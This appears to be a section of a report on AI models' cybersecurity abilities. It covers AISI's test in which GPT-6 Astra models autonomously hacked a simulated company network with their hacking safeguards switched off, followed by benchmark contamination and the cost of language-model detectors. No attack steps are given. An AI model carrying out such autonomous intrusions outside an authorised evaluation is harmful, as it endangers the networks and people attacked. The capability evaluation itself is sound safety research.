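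| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI had deliberately left a way into its earlier networks, but not into this one. It found that both Astra models did original security research, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. Progress had been very fast. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier simulation, which would take a person about 20 hours, and that it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

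According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the test conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking. The network had automated defences, but nobody was watching for intruders and responding to them. A setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, although they had no login details. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users.

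Other conditions made the task harder, since the models had no internet access and a smaller network offers fewer ways in. AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools or more time might have improved performance. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with a larger budget.

Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra usually succeeds on this network. If its true success rate there were below about 78%, the chance of 12 straight successes would be less than 5%. But all the runs used the same network, and repeating them can't show how much success varies between networks.

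The result does show that general training can produce skills that work in a complicated security setting. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI increasingly sees hacking ability as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. This is probably the closest any system has come to fulfilling the hope behind the 2018 claim, that progress elsewhere would carry over to security.

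In a test like Zero Energy, a model writes commands and code and reads what other programs return, mostly as text. GPT-6.2 Astra could solve it without being able to classify raw packets, identify a chip from its power use or tell a real finger from a copy, so its result is not evidence that one representation suits every type of data.

A model with such programming skills could perhaps train a suitable detector for each data type itself, though Zero Energy did not test this ability. This would still be method reuse, with the model in place of the engineer, and the detector would still need representative data from the target.

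### Could the models have seen the answers?

Contamination is a form of data leakage in which a model's training data contain the test questions or their answers. Unlike coverage, it doesn't help with new examples. The risk is high for security benchmarks that use public databases. For example, when a model has to name a weakness, the correct answer is often online next to the description.

Yang and colleagues addressed this by repeating the task with flaws listed in 2025 and security advisories from 2024 and 2025. All five models in the table above scored lower on the recent data, by 2.7 points for GPT-5 up to 8.8 points for the instruction-following Foundation-Sec. The drops could be due to memorized answers on the original test or to harder examples on the new one, which also drew on a second database.

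The reasoning version of Foundation-Sec led Llama 8B by 22.2 points on the older flaws and 23.1 points on the recent ones. If memorized answers had produced this lead, it should have been smaller on the recent flaws. But a new test protects against contamination only temporarily, because later models may train on the 2025 entries.

Contamination is a much weaker objection to the Zero Energy result. The network was new, the models had no internet access, and AISI had not planted a route, so no description of one could have leaked. The models surely used knowledge of common software from their training, but a human expert would also use such knowledge.

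Prompted models were poor detectors on the BGL, HDFS and Thunderbird logs, despite possible contamination. These datasets are public and widely used, so the models may well have seen parts of them during training.

### Cost and speed

A language model is far too slow to inspect every connection on a busy network. In Atif and Ali's test, XGBoost was about 5,800 times as fast as RoBERTa, which is itself much smaller than GPT-5 or GPT-6.

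Small specialized models can reduce the cost of searching code for vulnerabilities. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco releases Antares, open-weight small models for locating code vulnerabilities* (2026) puts the price of running Cisco's 500-task benchmark at under $1 for Antares, $12.50 for the general model GLM-5.2 and $141 for GPT-5.5. Antares can also run on a company's own computers, so the company doesn't have to send private code to an outside service. This is a good reason to keep training security models even if general ones are equally accurate.

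General models are quickly getting cheaper. The median cost of solving Zero Energy fell by about 60% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. The Decoder reports that one large test in AISI's easier network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though cheaper models don't necessarily get as far.

A team can also run the expensive general model only on the events that a fast detector flags. GPT-5.5 cost about 28 cents per task on Cisco's benchmark. If checking a network event cost the same, a company with a million events a day would pay about $282,000 a day to check them all. In the earlier example, a fast detector reduced those events to about 1,095 alarms, which would cost about $310 to check. The general model could dismiss many of the false alarms, but it would not see the attacks that the fast detector missed.
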